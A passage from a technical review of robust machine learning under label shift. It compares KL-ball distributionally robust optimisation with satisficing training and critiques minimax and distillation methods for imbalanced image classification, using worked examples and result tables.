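Here p is the training distribution. The loss may exceed T when the population changes, but only in proportion to the size of the change. If λ is small, performance gets worse slowly as the change grows.

### Computing λ

The condition covers infinitely many distributions, but it reduces to a single inequality. Moving the KL term to the left shows that T must be at least the maximum over P of the expected loss minus λ KL(P‖p). The exponential tilt attains that maximum, so the condition becomes

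λ ln E_p[exp(loss/λ)] ≤ T

The left-hand side is the second term of the KL dual. It falls from the highest loss to the average loss as λ grows, so bisection finds the smallest λ that satisfies the constraint. If T is below the average training loss, no λ satisfies it. If T is at least the highest loss, the smallest λ is zero.

The table applies this to the classifier with errors of 10%, 20% and 40% on three balanced classes, allowing only the class shares to change. The true worst-case error is 29.0% at 0.1 nats and 35.7% at 0.5 nats.

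| Target T | Smallest λ | Bound at 0.1 nats | Bound at 0.5 nats | Radius where the bound is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.48 | 29.8% | 48.9% | 0.04 |
| 26% | 0.30 | 29.0% | 41.0% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 31.1% | 35.7% | 0.49 |
| 38% | 0.02 | 38.2% | 38.9% | 1.10 |

On a plot of worst-case error against radius, each bound is a straight line that starts at the target T, touches the curve at one point, and lies above it everywhere else. A low target makes the line steep, so it gives only a weak bound for large shifts.

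Training with a KL radius, like satisficing, gives a guarantee about populations outside the ball, because the dual bound holds at every distance and rises linearly with the KL divergence. For example, a classifier with a worst-case error of 29.0% at 0.1 nats, where λ is 0.28, has an error of at most 29.0% + 0.28 × (KL − 0.1) on any other mix of the classes. Yan and colleagues therefore overstate the difference for KL balls when they argue that only satisficing covers populations outside the ball. A user who trains with a radius does, however, have to derive this bound from the dual.

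The two approaches can still select different classifiers. Suppose there are three to choose from:

- an uneven one, with errors of 10%, 20% and 40%;
- an intermediate one, with errors of 16%, 23% and 32%;
- an even one, with an error of 24% on every class.

Robust training over a KL ball selects the uneven classifier at radii below about 0.0014 and the even one at larger radii, but never the intermediate one. Satisficing selects the uneven classifier for targets below about 23.8%, the intermediate one for targets between there and 24%, and the even one for targets at 24% or above.

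This illustrates a general result, cited by Yan and colleagues, that every solution for a ball also solves the satisficing problem for some T, but the reverse is guaranteed only for convex losses. The extra satisficing solutions are not obviously an advantage, since in the example, at every radius, either the uneven or the even classifier has a lower worst-case error than the intermediate one.

### Choosing the target

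The main argument for a target loss is that people understand losses better than nats. A hospital may know that it can tolerate an error of 5%, but not whether the radius should be 0.1 nats.

However, networks train on cross-entropy, and a tolerable cross-entropy is no easier to choose than a radius. Yan and colleagues usually set T to (1 + ε) times the lowest average training loss, so the user must still choose ε. They point out that the right ε depends on how much the losses vary. If the highest and lowest losses differ by only 0.1% of the average, a target 1% above the average is so loose that λ is zero. A different problem arises when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, because its average loss and any modest multiple of it are then close to zero.

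As alternatives, they suggest setting the target at a point between the lowest and highest loss, or at the average loss plus a multiple of the variance. Both adapt to the data, but a user would not have named either loss in advance. They also recommend cross-validation, which can be used to choose a radius too.

Once T is fixed, training has to find both λ and the network. For a given λ, the algorithm minimises the average of exp((loss − T)/λ) by ordinary gradient descent. If the average falls to 1 or below, that λ is achievable and the algorithm tries a smaller one; otherwise it tries a larger one. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the λ is unachievable, because gradient descent on a deep network may have stopped at a poor solution.

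Unlike minimising the logarithmic formula directly, this method gets an unbiased gradient from a mini-batch. Subtracting T also keeps the exponentials from becoming very large or very small. The gradient is no longer unbiased when the adversary can change only class shares, because the exponential is then applied to the mean loss of each class, which has to be estimated. If the estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and λ is also 0.5, the exponential is on average 65% too high. Noise in class-loss estimates causes a similar problem for AdvShift's adversary. Yan and colleagues reduce this noise by drawing several examples from each class they sample.

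### When the size or direction of the shift is known

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares DRO with satisficing when the user has partial information about the coming shift. It measures shifts by Wasserstein distance, so its results apply to label shift only by analogy.

DRO's bound on the loss in the new population grows only with the part of the shift outside the ball, but a larger ball makes the solution more cautious. The bound for satisficing grows with the whole shift, though more slowly than for ordinary training, and the user also accepts the extra loss that the target T allows.

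DRO had a lower loss overall than satisficing when Li and colleagues simulated shifts of known size but unknown direction, and satisficing also did worse than ordinary training. They simulated a shop that orders two products before it knows the demand, with 500 random directions for each size of shift. With DRO, the user can set the radius to the known size, so that the ball contains the new population. For satisficing, Li and colleagues set T to the highest loss that the ordinary solution could suffer from a shift of that size.

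Their rule for choosing T may be part of the problem. In the three-class example, a known shift of 0.1 nats would give T = 29.0%. For that classifier, the satisficing bound for this target is exact at a radius of 0.37 nats, nearly four times the known shift. With this rule, satisficing therefore guards against a much larger shift than the user expects.

Satisficing can do better when the direction is known but the user greatly underestimates the size. Its bound on the harm from the shift is lower than DRO's if

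planned distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L

where L limits how fast the loss can change with distance and k is the rate that satisficing achieves. If satisficing halves the rate, the planned shift must be no more than half the true one.

In the shop simulation, satisficing could beat DRO when the user greatly underestimated the shift, if demand rose mainly for the product whose shortages cost more. For the same kind of shift, DRO did better when the user overestimated it. If demand rose mainly for the other product, satisficing got worse quickly as the planned shift grew. In a second simulation, with ten stores, the ranking after an overestimate depended on the price of stock. DRO ordered too much when stock was cheap, and satisficing ordered too much when stock was expensive.

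A simpler method is usually available when the direction of a label shift is known. For example, a clinic that expects more pneumonia in winter can correct its program's outputs for a plausible winter prevalence.

### Splitting the divergence in two

The KL divergence of a whole population splits into a part for the labels and a part for the inputs within each label. If P_y is the distribution of inputs in class y, and P̂_y is its training version, the chain rule gives

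KL(P‖P̂) = KL(π‖p) + Σ_y π_y KL(P_y‖P̂_y)

Yan and colleagues use this to give each part its own rate. Their hierarchical version requires, for every population,

expected loss ≤ T + λ₁ KL(π‖p) + λ₂ Σ_y π_y KL(P_y‖P̂_y)

and minimises λ₁ + wλ₂, where the weight w expresses how much the user cares about changes within classes.

The condition simplifies in two steps. For fixed class shares, the worst change within class y raises its loss to

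M_y = λ₂ ln E_{x|y}[exp(loss/λ₂)]

The worst label distribution is then an exponential tilt that uses M_y as the loss of each class, so the condition becomes

λ₁ ln Σ_y p_y exp(M_y/λ₁) ≤ T

As λ₂ grows without limit, M_y falls to the ordinary mean loss L_y, and only label shift remains. Setting w to zero has this effect because λ₂ then carries no penalty and can grow freely. DRO over a label ball also allows only label shift, but it uses a radius instead of T. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the adversary can reweight individual examples at a single rate, as in an example-level ball.

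Protecting against changes within classes as well requires a much larger λ₁. In the three-class example with T = 30%, λ₁ is 0.11 if only the labels can shift. With λ₂ = 3, a change within the classes of 0.01 nats on average may add at most three percentage points of error. M_y then rises to 11.6%, 22.8% and 44.1% for the three classes, and λ₁ more than doubles to 0.24. If λ₂ is below about 1.35, no λ₁ meets the target.

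The protection also doesn't extend to populations containing inputs that the reference distribution rules out, because their KL divergence from it is infinite. For example, reweighting X-rays from the training set can represent a milder mix of cases, but not images from a new scanner.

### A label-shift experiment

Yan and colleagues tested the plain version, with a single λ, on a two-class HIV-1 dataset with 1,360 positive and 5,230 negative examples. They set aside 329 positives and 330 negatives and trained a linear model on the rest. They drew test sets of 400 from the held-out examples with different class shares, five sets for each of 21 distances from 0 to 0.20 nats. For satisficing, they set targets 10% and 50% above the lowest training loss.

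| Method | Positives, at 0 | Negatives, at 0 | Overall, at 0 | Overall, at 0.10 | Overall, at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.7% | 97.3% | 91.7% | 86.3% | 84.4% |
| Learned example weights | 83.4% | 96.4% | 92.0% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| CVaR | 87.5% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Satisficing, 10% above | 83.2% | 96.0% | 91.6% | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| Satisficing, 50% above | 88.7% | 88.8% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 90.0% |

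With the looser target, the model does equally well on both classes, so its overall accuracy barely depends on the class shares. The tighter target improves slightly on ERM under shift with almost no downside, but learning a weight for each example does slightly better at every distance in the table.

The stated distances don't match the description of the data, according to which 17% of the training set is positive. At distance zero, the test set should have the same share. But ERM's reported accuracies there (91.7% overall, 80.7% on positives and 97.3% on negatives) imply that about 34% of the test set is positive, as does the reported F1 score. At a stated distance of 0.20, the share is about 75%. If the training set is as described, the true distances are about 0.08 nats instead of zero and 0.78 nats instead of 0.20.

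The error understates how much accuracy the robust model gives up when there is no shift. On a population with 17% positives, these class accuracies give ERM 94.4% and the looser target 88.8%, a drop of nearly six points instead of three. The looser target beats ERM only when about half the population is positive, roughly 0.3 nats from the training mix.

### Long-tailed images and the wrong worst class

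Yan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-32 on long-tailed CIFAR, allowing only class shares to shift. They combined satisficing with each of three losses, cross-entropy, LDAM and focal loss. LDAM requires a wider margin of confidence for rarer classes, and focal loss gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly. The table shows average and worst-class test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Ratio 10: average | Worst class | Ratio 100: average | Worst class |
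|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 65.8% | 52.0% | 14.7% |
| Satisficing | 76.3% | 66.4% | 61.8% | 50.3% |
| Focal loss | 73.6% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| Satisficing with focal loss | 74.8% | 63.8% | 59.3% | 49.0% |
| LDAM | 81.9% | 71.6% | 59.6% | 9.5% |
| Satisficing with LDAM | 82.9% | 75.1% | 70.7% | 61.0% |

Satisficing improved every loss, with the largest gains at a ratio of 100, where it raised worst-class accuracy by at least 34 points. On CIFAR-100 at the same ratio, it raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points, but every method misclassified every example in its worst class. At that ratio, the rarest CIFAR-100 class has only five training images.

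However, the baseline is weak. At a ratio of 100 on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues reported 69.3% for ERM, above the 61.8% for satisficing here. The networks and training procedures differ, so the size of these gains may not carry over to a better-trained network.

Despite the gains, Yan and colleagues warn that worst-class accuracy can fall below ERM's. Satisficing concentrates on the class with the highest training loss, which in long-tailed data is usually the rarest. This can be the wrong class to concentrate on, because the class with the lowest test accuracy may be one that the network fits well in training but whose test images look different from its training images.

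Their table contains only one such result, and it is poor evidence for this explanation. At a ratio of 10, satisficing with focal loss reaches a worst-class accuracy of 63.8%, below ERM's 65.8%. But focal loss alone reaches only 62.3%, so the drop comes from the focal loss, and satisficing recovers part of it.

They attribute the mismatch to a change in the images within a class. Overfitting would produce the same mismatch, because a network that memorises its training images has high training accuracy and low test accuracy even if the population hasn't changed. The distinction affects the remedy, because held-out images from the original population would show which classes the network has overfitted, but not which classes will look different after deployment.

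### When label shift is the wrong assumption

Suppose the images of class B change after deployment, so that the classifier's error on B rises from 20% to 50%. Its errors on A and C stay at 10% and 40%, and the classes remain equally common. The overall error is then 33.3%, which exceeds the limit of 29.0% for a ball of radius 0.1 even though the label distribution hasn't changed.

Training against the label ball could make the problem worse. With the original errors, the worst label distribution at a radius of 0.1 nats puts only 27% of the weight on B, which makes up a third of the training data. With the new errors, the worst-case error at that radius is 40.5%.

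The hierarchical bound with T = 30% and λ₂ = 3 does cover this change, if a new mix of the same images can produce it. Such a change needs at least 0.22 nats within class B, or 0.07 nats over the whole population. The error bound is then 52%, well above the actual 33.3%.

Unlabelled data from the new population can sometimes refute the label-shift assumption, but they can't confirm it. They can refute it because, under label shift, the distribution of the classifier's outputs must be a mixture of the distributions it produced for each class before. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result by constructing two populations with the same inputs but different labels, which no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish.

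Their classifiers return a set of plausible labels for each input, and the set is meant to contain the true label at least 90% of the time in every class. This requires a separate threshold for each class. Under pure label shift, thresholds computed on the old population remain valid because the distribution of scores within each class hasn't changed.

Under other shifts, the old thresholds gave mixed results. Han and colleagues moved a classifier for 65 kinds of object from clip art to photographs. A threshold shared by all classes included the right label for 98.1% of photographs overall, but for only 19.2% in the worst class. Using a separate threshold for each class, set on the clip art, raised the worst-class figure to 86.4%. When they moved an action-recognition system to a dataset recorded with different sensors, separate thresholds included the right label for only 49.4% of examples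 overall and almost none in the worst class.

### How many new labels an audit needs

With labelled examples from the new population, we don't need to assume label shift. Han and colleagues show that estimating the thresholds for all K classes to within ε takes a number of labels per class proportional to (log K)/ε². Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels, while adding classes raises the number per class only slowly.

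Even for a rough audit, their procedure needs at least 74 labels per class with 60 classes and 95% confidence that every threshold is high enough. If a class has fewer, the procedure sets its threshold to infinity, which puts that class in every set and makes its inclusion uninformative. The same formula gives a minimum of 101 labels per class for 1,000 classes. More labels also make the sets smaller and so more useful. At 79 per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds without the joint guarantee, and at 149 they were 2.25 times as large.

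Error rates follow a similar rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 390 labeled examples per class are enough to estimate the error rates of 60 classes all to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 classes, 530 per class are enough. ImageNet's validation set, which covers 1,000 classes, has 50 per class.

These counts assume that someone can collect examples of each class on demand. If cases are labelled in the order patients arrive, rare classes determine how many labels are needed. With two classes, the procedure of Han and colleagues needs 42 labelled cases of each. At a clinic where 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, finding 42 cases means labelling about 42,000 X-rays on average.

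## Minimax training with few examples of the rare classes

Adversarial reweighting fails in two ways when rare classes have few training examples. The class weights lose their effect once a network fits its training data, as in group DRO, and the error estimates for rare classes are too noisy to guide the adversary's choice of weights. The remedies so far come from worst-class training, where the adversary's weights are not restricted to a KL ball.

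### Why loss weights fade

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. This took more than 100 passes, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

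To see why weights fade, let m be the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the score for the other one. When m is large, the cross-entropy with weight w is

w ln(1 + exp(−m)) ≈ exp(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore acts like subtracting ln 256, or about 5.5, from the margin. A network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, and the 5.5 matters less as the margins grow. Suppose class A lies at −1 on a line, class B lies at 1 with a weight of 256, and the score for B over A is s(x − b). The best boundary b is about −ln(256)/(2s), which is −0.28 when s is 10 and −0.03 when s is 100. As s grows, the boundary approaches the midpoint for any weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect.

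An ℓ2 penalty stops the margins from growing indefinitely. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it preserved some of the effect of weighting the loss, while dropout did not. But the user then has to tune the penalty to get the intended class weighting, with no obvious rule for doing so. Removing images of one class had a lasting effect on the predictions, which weighting the loss did not undo.

*Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022) reports an applied case where experts assigned higher costs to four kinds of mistake. Two cost-sensitive methods gave no significant improvement on a network with a training loss of about 0.003. On a smaller network that fitted the data less well, one method reduced the total cost from 434 to 381 and the other reduced it to 414.

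### A loss that adjusts the scores

Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, address both failures. Their method alternates between training a network for a target label distribution π and moving π towards the hard classes. It aims at

max_π min_θ Σ_y π_y e_y(θ)

instead of min_θ max_π. They prefer this relaxation because the lowest achievable error is concave in π, which makes it easier to maximise. The relaxed value can be too optimistic, though. Suppose only two classifiers are available, one with errors of 10% on A and 50% on B, and the other with the reverse. Both have a worst-class error of 50%, but the relaxed problem has a value of 30%, reached when the classes are equally common.

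For the training step, Choi and Seo replace class weights with a targeted logit-adjustment loss. It adds

τ(ln p_y − ln π_y)

to the score of each class y before computing the cross-entropy. Suppose a class makes up 1% of the training data and 10% of the target, and there is only one other class. With τ = 1, the adjustment lowers the rare class's score by 2.4 relative to the other's. The network has to raise that score by 2.4 to compensate. At test time there is no adjustment, so the network predicts the rare class more often. If the network could learn the true probabilities, it would output the corrected probabilities of Saerens and colleagues.

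Adjusting the scores solves the fading problem only if training stops early enough or something limits the margins, a condition missing from Choi and Seo's claim. An adjustment of c turns the loss into ln(1 + exp(−(m − c))), which for large margins is close to exp(c) exp(−m). This is the same as giving the loss a weight of exp(c), so the adjustment's effect fades just as a weight's does. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, note that on separable data the standard logit-adjusted loss eventually leads to the same boundary as cross-entropy. Post-hoc logit adjustment avoids this because it changes the scores after training.

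The adjusted loss does have the practical advantage of keeping gradients bounded. A weight of 11 multiplies the gradient on a badly misclassified example by 11, which can destabilise training. An adjustment of 2.4 has the same effect as that weight on a well-fitted example, but the gradient on any score never exceeds 1. The adjustment also reduces the loss on the common class, so on well-fitted examples the ratio between the two classes' effective weights is 121 instead of 11.

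*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) recommends multiplying the scores by class-specific factors to keep the decision boundary from reverting to the midpoint between classes. These factors remain effective after the network fits its data, but they can harm rare classes at the start of training.

### Steering by five images

If a network makes no errors on its training data, the adversary can't use those errors to compare classes, so Choi and Seo split the training set. The network trains on 80% of each class, and the adversary measures errors on the other 20%. After five passes with π fixed at the training shares, they update π for 295 passes. They then fix π again and train for 30 passes on all the data, so that the network also learns from the held-out images.

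A class with 25 images supplies only five to the adversary. If the network's true error on that class is 40%, it has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of getting all five right, which gives a measured error of 0%. The error can also be overestimated. If the true error is 10%, there is also about an 8% chance that the measured error is 40% or more.

The usual exponentiated update, as in group DRO, uses the factor exp(α ê_y), where ê_y is the measured error. Choi and Seo propose linear ascent, which needs only the identity of the worst class:

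π ← (1 − α)π + αv

Here v puts a weight of 1/M on each of the M classes with the highest measured error. The next table compares the updates for three classes that start with equal shares. Classes A and B have well-measured errors of 10% and 20%, and C has a true error of 40% but only five held-out images. The step sizes are those in Choi and Seo's experiments, 0.1 for the exponentiated update and 0.01 for linear ascent, with M = 1.

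| Measured error on C | Probability | C's share after 100 exponentiated updates | C's share after 100 linear steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| 20% | 26% | 42% | about 44% |
| 40% | 35% | 84% | 76% |
| 60% | 23% | 98% | 76% |
| 80% or 100% | 9% | over 99% | 76% |

The table holds the classifier fixed, but in training its errors would change in response to the new shares. Even so, repeated updates don't average out the noise, because the adversary uses the same five images each time. When there are no observed errors on C, both adversaries give too little weight to the hardest class. Linear ascent does better when the noise changes the size of C's error but not its rank, because overestimates then have no effect.

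Linear ascent goes wrong when two classes have similar errors, because it takes a full step however small the gap between them. If C's error on a larger held-out set were 21%, a hundred linear steps would still raise its share to 76%, compared with 45% for the exponentiated update.

Choi and Seo's theoretical case for linear ascent uses the errors of an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with five rare classes. The network's errors on the rare classes ranged from 67% to 96%. With 16 images per class, the true worst class has one of the three highest measured errors more than 99% of the time. However, their experiments on this kind of data used M = 1 and, in the most imbalanced case, had only ten held-out images per rare class. With those settings, linear ascent would pick the true worst class only about 56% of the time. The mistake would usually be small, because the other likely choices also have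 errors above 85%.

They compare this failure probability with the mean squared error of exp(ê_y), which measures something else. Their exponentiated update also uses exp(0.1 ê_y), which is much less sensitive to noise.

Linear ascent also increases the weight on the worst class faster, an advantage unrelated to noise. In the same dataset, each rare class starts with a weight of 0.2%, its share of the training data. One linear step raises the worst class's weight to 1.2%, while one exponentiated update raises it to 0.22%. Part of the benefit in the experiments may therefore come from this speed.

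The convergence theorem guarantees little at these settings. It assumes exact errors and the best possible network for each π. Even then, its bound on the remaining gap in error is 2√2 K√K α for K classes when M = 1. With α = 0.01, this is 89 percentage points for ten classes and about 2,800 for 100 classes.

### Results on imbalanced CIFAR

Choi and Seo trained a ResNet-32 five times per method on the usual long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on step-imbalanced versions, where half the classes are rare, with the same number of examples each. Each cell gives worst-class accuracy, then balanced accuracy.

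| Dataset and imbalance ratio | Cross-entropy | Logit-adjusted loss | Choi and Seo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 long-tailed, 10 | 72.5%, 82.3% | 72.6%, 84.3% | 74.5%, 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10 long-tailed, 100 | 35.6%, 66.1% | 56.0%, 74.3% | 59.8%, 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 step, 10 | 33.2%, 77.5% | 55.9%, 82.7% | 70.2%, 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 step, 100 | 3.2%, 56.8% | 41.7%, 72.2% | 51.5%, 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100 long-tailed, 5 | 15.2%, 55.1% | 22.2%, 55.7% | 24.0%, 48.4% |
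| CIFAR-100 long-tailed, 10 | 9.8%, 49.9% | 16.8%, 50.8% | 19.2%, 43.1% |
| CIFAR-100 step, 5 | 11.4%, 54.0% | 18.2%, 55.9% | 21.6%, 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 step, 10 | 5.6%, 48.6% | 13.0%, 51.9% | 16.0%, 47.1% |

The other baselines included weighted cross-entropy, focal loss, LDAM and a loss designed to raise the geometric mean of the class accuracies. Choi and Seo's method had the highest worst-class accuracy in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 10, LDAM with delayed reweighting was best, with 76.9%. The largest gains over the logit-adjusted loss were on step-imbalanced CIFAR-10, where class sizes don't distinguish the hard rare classes from the easier ones, so an adversary that measures errors helps more.

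Balanced accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower than with the logit-adjusted loss. On CIFAR-100, the gain in worst-class accuracy was only 2 to 3 points, or two to three of the 100 test images per class.

The ablation varies the two components separately. It shows worst-class accuracy, with the same data split and training phases throughout.

| Dataset and imbalance ratio | Weights, exponentiated | Weights, linear | Adjusted scores, exponentiated | Adjusted scores, linear |
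|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 long-tailed, 10 | 74.1% | 73.9% | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10 long-tailed, 100 | 49.7% | 54.4% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 step, 10 | 65.1% | 67.0% | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 step, 100 | 27.4% | 25.0% | 43.7% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 long-tailed, 5 | 18.6% | 21.2% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100 long-tailed, 10 | 9.8% | 13.4% | 12.8% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 step, 5 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 18.8% | 21.6% |
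| CIFAR-100 step, 10 | 0.2% | 14.2% | 13.4% | 16.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the adjusted scores account for most of the gain. With weights and linear ascent on the step-imbalanced version at a ratio of 100, the adversary's final share for the worst class averaged 47%, about 240 times that class's share of the training data. The network classified only 25% of the class correctly. With adjusted scores, it classified 51.5% correctly with a share of just 18%. This is what one would expect if the weights had lost their effect.

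The comparison isn't quite fair, however. Choi and Seo set τ to 2.25 on CIFAR-10, which makes the score adjustment more than twice as strong as π requires, but they did not apply a similar exponent to the weights. In the two-class example above, τ = 2.25 is equivalent, on well-fitted examples, to a weight ratio of about 49,000 instead of 11. Weights that extreme might make training fail, but a moderate exponent would be worth testing.

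Choi and Seo also argue that weights damage the features a network learns. They support this with one pair of networks, where the adjusted scores raised accuracy on cats from 22.4% to 65.0%. But the weighted network in that pair is a poor example, because its balanced accuracy was about 58%, well below the average of 63.1% over the five runs of the same method.

### A teacher's soft labels

In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) use distillation, training a student network on the class probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each image. The student minimises its worst-class loss against an exponentiated adversary that uses losses measured on held-out images. They use the same score adjustment as Choi and Seo, with τ = 1, and credit it to earlier work by Narasimhan and Menon. *Cost-Sensitive Self-Training for Optimizing Non-Decomposable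 Metrics* (2023) describes that earlier work as combining logit adjustment with loss weights.

Soft labels can prevent the fading. Suppose a teacher gives an image a 70% chance of being a dog and a 30% chance of being a cat, and the adversary gives cats five times the weight of dogs. The student's loss is lowest when it gives "cat" a probability of 1.5/(1.5 + 0.7), or 68%. This target stays the same however long the student trains. If the label were just "dog", the best answer would be 100% dog under any positive weights. Soft labels lose this advantage if the teacher is nearly certain about every training image, so Wang and colleagues also try softening its probabilities.

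Soft labels can also reduce the noise. The student's loss on class y becomes

Σ_i t_y(x_i) ℓ(y, f(x_i)) / Σ_i t_y(x_i)

where t_y(x) is the teacher's probability for class y. An image that the teacher rates 20% cat counts as a fifth of a cat, so a rare class draws information from more than its own few images. The held-out images don't even need true labels. But the teacher's mistakes can mislead the adversary. With an ordinary teacher on long-tailed CIFAR-10, the student's worst-class accuracy was 63.9% when the adversary used the teacher's labels and 73.6% when it used true ones. With a teacher trained for balanced accuracy, the figures were 75.6% and 75.4%.

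The next table gives worst-class accuracy, followed by average accuracy (balanced on the long-tailed data). TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 long-tailed | CIFAR-100 long-tailed | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no teacher | 86.5%, 93.7% | 57.3%, 76.3% | 0.0%, 43.3% | 10.8%, 58.6% |
| Robust, no teacher | 90.1%, 92.7% | 74.8%, 80.3% | 10.3%, 44.3% | 16.3%, 50.5% |
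| Ordinary teacher and student | 87.7%, 94.3% | 36.7%, 69.5% | 0.0%, 43.9% | 4.2%, 59.7% |
| Best robust student | 90.9%, 92.5% | 75.6%, 80.8% | 13.2%, 31.9% | 17.8%, 47.8% |

Ordinary distillation lowered accuracy on the worst class of long-tailed CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. Most of the robust method's gain came from robust training without a teacher, and distillation added only one to three points. That addition is probably overstated, because the teacher and student combination was chosen from several by test accuracy.

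Wang and colleagues also gave the adversary much more data. They used half the original test set for validation, which gives 500 labelled images per class on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100. Choi and Seo used as few as ten per class, taken from the training data. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but only Choi and Seo tested an adversary with so few images.

### Adding a KL radius

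Neither paper tests a finite KL radius, but the score adjustment would work with one unchanged, since it accepts any π. If π is an exponential tilt of the training distribution, the adjustment subtracts e_y/λ from each class's score, up to a constant. In the three-class example, a radius of 0.1 lowers C's score by about 1.1 relative to A's during training. τ has to stay at 1, because other values change the radius. Setting it to 2.25 effectively divides λ by 2.25, which increases a radius of 0.1 to about 0.42.

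The data split and the soft labels would work with any radius, and a small radius would also limit the damage from noisy estimates. In a ball of radius 0.1 around the training distribution, a class with 0.2% of the training data can't exceed 5% of the population, far below the 47% in Choi and Seo's experiment.

Linear ascent is harder to adapt because it moves π towards a population containing only the worst class, which lies outside a small ball. It could instead move π towards the furthest mixture of p and the worst class that still lies in the ball, and π would never leave the ball because the ball is convex. In the three-class example at r = 0.1, this mixture gives an error of 28.8%, close to the worst case of 29.0%. With 1,000 balanced classes, it would approximate the worst case poorly. If the class errors follow the normal distribution used earlier for ImageNet, giving one class as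 much weight as a radius of 0.1 allows adds about 2 points to the error, whereas the exponential tilt adds nearly 8. Mixing in many hard classes would narrow the gap, but the adversary would then have to rank more classes correctly.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a finite radius with a variant that mixes the adversary's class distribution with the uniform distribution. With ten classes and equal weight on the two distributions, no class can exceed 55% of the population, and the mixture stays within 0.63 nats of uniform. They used this variant to trade off worst-class accuracy against balanced accuracy, and some of the resulting ResNet-32 students had a better combination of the two than their larger ResNet-56 teachers.

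The most direct untried experiment is to run AdvShift with adjusted scores instead of weights and held-out errors instead of training losses. It would address the case Zhang and colleagues left open, where the network fits all its training data.
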